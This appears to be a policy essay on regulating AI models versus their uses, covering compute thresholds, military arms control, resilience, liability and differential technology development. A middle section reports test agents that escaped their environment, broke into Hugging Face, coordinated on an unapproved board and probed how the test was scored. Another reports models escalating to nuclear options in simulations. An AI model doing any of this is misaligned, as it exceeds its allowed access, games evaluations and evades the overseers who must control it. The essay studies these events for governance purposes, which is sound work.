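Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists four risks to examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

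*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects to governing AI by compute. Under the laws of war, states judge a new weapon by its effects on soldiers and civilians. By the same logic, a model becomes a weapon when somebody develops, modifies or deploys it to produce military effects, however little compute it took to train. A compute threshold could miss a small model that guides a missile while burdening a large one that answers questions about tax. This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but a weaker objection to testing large models, because regulators test them when nobody yet knows what people will use them for.

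Bans on particular uses are easiest to enforce against organisations that can be identified and located. If an employer installs emotion-recognition cameras, its staff can complain and a regulator can fine it. An anonymous criminal has no staff to complain and no money that a regulator can reach. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Limits on what armies may do

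*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports proposals from 2024 for states to ban the use of weapons that operate independently of humans, agree on how to describe degrees of autonomy, and be more open about the autonomous weapons they plan and deploy.

Fujimoto and Benz doubt that arms controllers could check such limits yet. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the forbidden SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and they did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for software, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead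 of agreed limits.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the researcher Muhammad Amir claims that the most valuable military limits need no verification. He would require a human to authorise any use of lethal force, and would set up direct channels between the major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm. He argues that each side benefits from these restraints whatever the other does, because an army whose machines escalate without permission endangers itself first.

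This is convincing for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers. All of them tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. No government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

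This argument is much less convincing for drones. If the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs an operator's permission can't attack, while one that picks its own target still can. An army under fire would then gain by breaking the rule even if its enemy kept it. That is a prisoner's dilemma, so armies would need a way to check on each other after all.

### The case for resilience

The fullest argument for regulating uses is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept much of the generality argument. They think people can't make a general model safe by removing its harmful side, and that restrictions on who may have one will erode as training gets cheaper. But they conclude that governments should intervene later, when people use the models. Their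 analysis excludes military AI.

Their central point is that a model often lacks the information needed to tell harm from help. Suppose a criminal wants to trick an office worker into giving away a password. The criminal asks a model to summarise public profiles and, in a separate request, to write a friendly and persuasive email. A marketing department makes the same requests every day. Only the criminal's own software, which joins the steps together, reveals the plan, so a model that refused every such request would be useless for marketing. Email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training are better defences, and they also work against criminals who write their own emails.

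Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to races between companies. Steamboat operators and meatpackers once cut corners on safety because other people paid for the accidents, and the races ended when regulation made the companies bear the cost. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind its more careful rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They concede that social media went differently, since its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators have been slow to act. AI will have some uses that resemble self-driving cars in this respect and some that resemble social media.

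Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the capacity of a society to withstand shocks and limit the damage. Resilience measures include protecting institutions such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, creating early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers, and helping software companies find flaws in their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who disagree about AI's future should be able to support all of these. They also want more competition and open-weight models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

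They reject what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences to build models, bans on open-weight release, and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. They think such measures are impractical to enforce for long and make society fragile. If everybody relies on a few companies' models, a single flaw affects all their users, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people ran Microsoft Windows. And a government that has relied only on keeping an ability secret has no other defence if somebody steals the weights.

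### Thompson's challenge and the reply

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI. He agreed that the economic evidence so far looked normal, but thought AI might be abnormal in its dangers, because an AI system that improves itself might acquire abilities nobody planned, while a car can't turn itself into a fighter jet. He wrote that this could force governments to adopt "extraordinary" regulation that stops companies from selling products judged too dangerous.

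Kapoor and Narayanan replied in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Anthropic, which came by unpublished letter and cut off hundreds of millions of people, would score highly on all three.

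They argue that extraordinary measures tend to grow. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best models, a government that wants to limit how many people have an ability must restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask people who favour such measures to say where they would stop. As a warning, they cite a 1995 bill, introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version covering people who knowingly aided a crime.

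The reply's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium is true of a model people have downloaded, but training a new frontier model depends on a supply of chips. The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears, because Kapoor and Narayanan regard American chip export controls as a modest intervention and think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

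Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation of why governments have neglected resilience is also the best objection to relying on it. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools to act, whereas a president can restrict one company with a single order. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government is not good at normal policymaking and urge it to improve. A minister who doubts that it will improve in time has some reason to prefer a cruder measure that works now.

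### An attack that no user chose

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could attack computers. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models found flaws in the test environment, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) notes that Hugging Face hosts over a million AI models.

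Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating the attack and published a 91-page report. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

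Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI system (Hendrix, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, 2026). It had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). OpenAI came forward a few days later.

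Rules on use are hard to apply to the attack because no user intended it. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says that the agents acted without any human's knowledge or approval, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) makes the same point about three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Nobody can be convicted under a hacking law that requires a person to have intended the intrusion. Rules that take effect when a company sells a product would not have covered the unreleased model either. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

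Hendrix reports that many saw OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" as a way of shifting blame from its executives and engineers to its AI, and Klonick argues that hype about "rogue AI" pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. The agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. OpenAI lost control of its own test, and once it identified itself, a regulator would have known whom to hold responsible.

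Narayanan and Kapoor took roughly this position in their September newsletter essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They say known precautions would have prevented the attack, and that society should build defences against specific dangers, starting with cyberattacks because agents can carry those out alone. They also think the episode supports their expectation that trouble would appear gradually, since the agents were caught while still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm.

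They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly models could improve at hacking. The first admission matters most for the choice between regulating uses and regulating models. If a developer's own experiments can harm outsiders, a rule on use has to cover those experiments, which makes it hard to distinguish from a rule on development.

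### How much liability can deter

Courts have punished unintended damage by software before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant to enter the machines without permission, even if he had not meant to damage them. The Foundation for American Innovation compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm and looks at the institutions people built in response to the worm. But Morris chose to release his program, so for agents that break out of a test, lawmakers would need a rule that makes the company pay whether or not anyone there intended the intrusion.

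How strongly such a rule deters a company depends on two things besides the harm H. One is the chance p that somebody traces the harm to the company and a court holds it responsible. The other is the amount A that it is able to pay. The company can expect to pay about

p × min(H, A).

If a company worth $1 billion causes $100 billion of damage and has a 50% chance of being held responsible, its expected payment is $0.5 billion, or 0.5% of the damage. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount the company could pay, and a duty to keep records and report incidents would raise the chance of it being held responsible. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did, so a less open company might have stayed unidentified for much longer.

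Liability deters few attackers who expect to die in the attack or never be traced, and compensation can't bring back the people an epidemic kills. Resilience works better here because many of its measures act before the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening synthetic DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which would stop an attacker who has a model's advice but has not yet made the pathogen, regardless of who the attacker is or which model they used.

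Neither answer satisfies people who expect superintelligence soon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. If a system could outwit the screeners and the courts as well as its developers, defences designed for human criminals would not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this danger as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Anyone who puts the risk at even a few per cent will want limits on the largest training runs as well as defences such as better email filters.

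### Changing the order of invention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people who can't prevent a dangerous technology might still influence when it arrives. He called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. It is compatible with a fairly strong belief in inevitability, because even if people eventually build everything that is possible and useful, it matters whether the vaccine comes before or after the engineered virus.

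Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing early. A safety technology, such as better laboratory containment, makes a risky technology less dangerous. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, protects people from the risky technology's effects. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides the same benefit with less risk. The approach requires somebody to foresee which technologies will be harmful or protective, and to have some influence over when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

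What matters is the length of time for which attackers have an ability and the public lacks protection. If attackers get it at time D and the protection is in place at time P, that period is

W = max(0, P − D).

Suppose attackers will have an ability in 12 months and the defence against it will take 30, which leaves 18 months of exposure. Bringing the defence forward by six months and delaying the attackers by six would cut the exposure to six months. The 30 months run until people are using the defence, which may be years after somebody invents it.

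### What fuel prices did to car patents

All this assumes that governments can redirect research, and there is good evidence that they can. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the effect of prices and policy on what people invent. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied this effect in the car industry in a 2016 paper. They sorted patents from 80 countries into "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and tested whether higher fuel prices led firms to invent more clean technology and less dirty technology.

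All firms in one country face similar fuel prices, but carmakers depend on different markets, so Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. They averaged the prices in its markets, giving more weight to countries where it had sought more patents in the past. A carmaker focused on Germany therefore faced a different price, including tax, from one focused on the United States. They then followed the same firms over time and allowed for other policies, such as research subsidies.

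A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms also tended to continue with whatever they had worked on before. This makes early intervention valuable, because a firm that has switched to clean research is likely to stay with it, but it also makes change slow. In a simulation, a 40% rise in fuel prices led the accumulated stock of clean inventions to overtake the dirty stock after about 15 years.

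The study counts patents rather than useful inventions, and a government can't randomly assign fuel prices as in an experiment. The fall in dirty patents is still impressive, because it suggests that incentives can replace one kind of research with another as well as add to the total.

AI companies respond to incentives too, but two features of the car industry helped incentives work there. A fuel tax penalises petrol engines but not electric ones, and progress on batteries does little to improve petrol engines. A tax on frontier training would fall equally on a model that designs vaccines and one that designs poisons, because they may be the same model. And 15 years is a long time in a field where open-weight models match the abilities of the best models within months.

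### When attackers and defenders share the tools

Automated search for software flaws is the hardest test, because the same tool serves both protective and dangerous work. It has also been through one such change already. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, have for years searched on a scale no human can match. Their makers gave them away to everyone, including criminals. They mostly helped defenders, who paid for much of the work and had better access to the systems they were testing. Google has since added language models to its own fuzzing tools.

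Kapoor and Narayanan recall that during the earlier transition, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they think language models might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are the most exposed, because few of them have anyone to run the tools.

A simple calculation shows where extra effort would help most. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 flaws. Defenders search first and find 90% of them, and attackers later find half of those that remain. If every user installs every repair, 100 flaws remain and attackers find 50. If users install only half of the repairs, the average machine still has 550 flaws and attackers find 275.

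| Flaws defenders find | Repairs users install | Open flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 275 |
| 99% | 50% | about 253 |
| 90% | 90% | 95 |

With so few repairs installed, a much better tool for finding flaws barely helps, while installing repairs on more machines cuts the number of flaws attackers can exploit by about two-thirds. The numbers are invented, and attackers may need only one flaw to break in. The calculation also leaves out what attackers learn from published repairs, which makes late installation even more dangerous.

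So differential development fails for the models themselves, because any improvement in automated search helps attackers as well as defenders. It can still work for the technologies around the model, because attackers have little use for software that writes and tests repairs, updates that install themselves, or programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan want rewards for reporting flaws to extend well beyond technology companies, and want schools and hospitals to have AI-assisted testing. Another option is to give defenders the strongest models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although Kapoor and Narayanan consider such programmes insufficient on their own.

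Biology is a more promising field for this approach because much of the protective work doesn't involve language models. Faster vaccine production, better masks and the screening of DNA orders would all hinder an attacker without making chatbots better at designing pathogens.

Research on making models behave as intended is a safety technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that it has also been pivotal to AI's commercial success, because customers don't want a model that insults them or ignores instructions. Funding this research may therefore speed up frontier development as well as make it safer.
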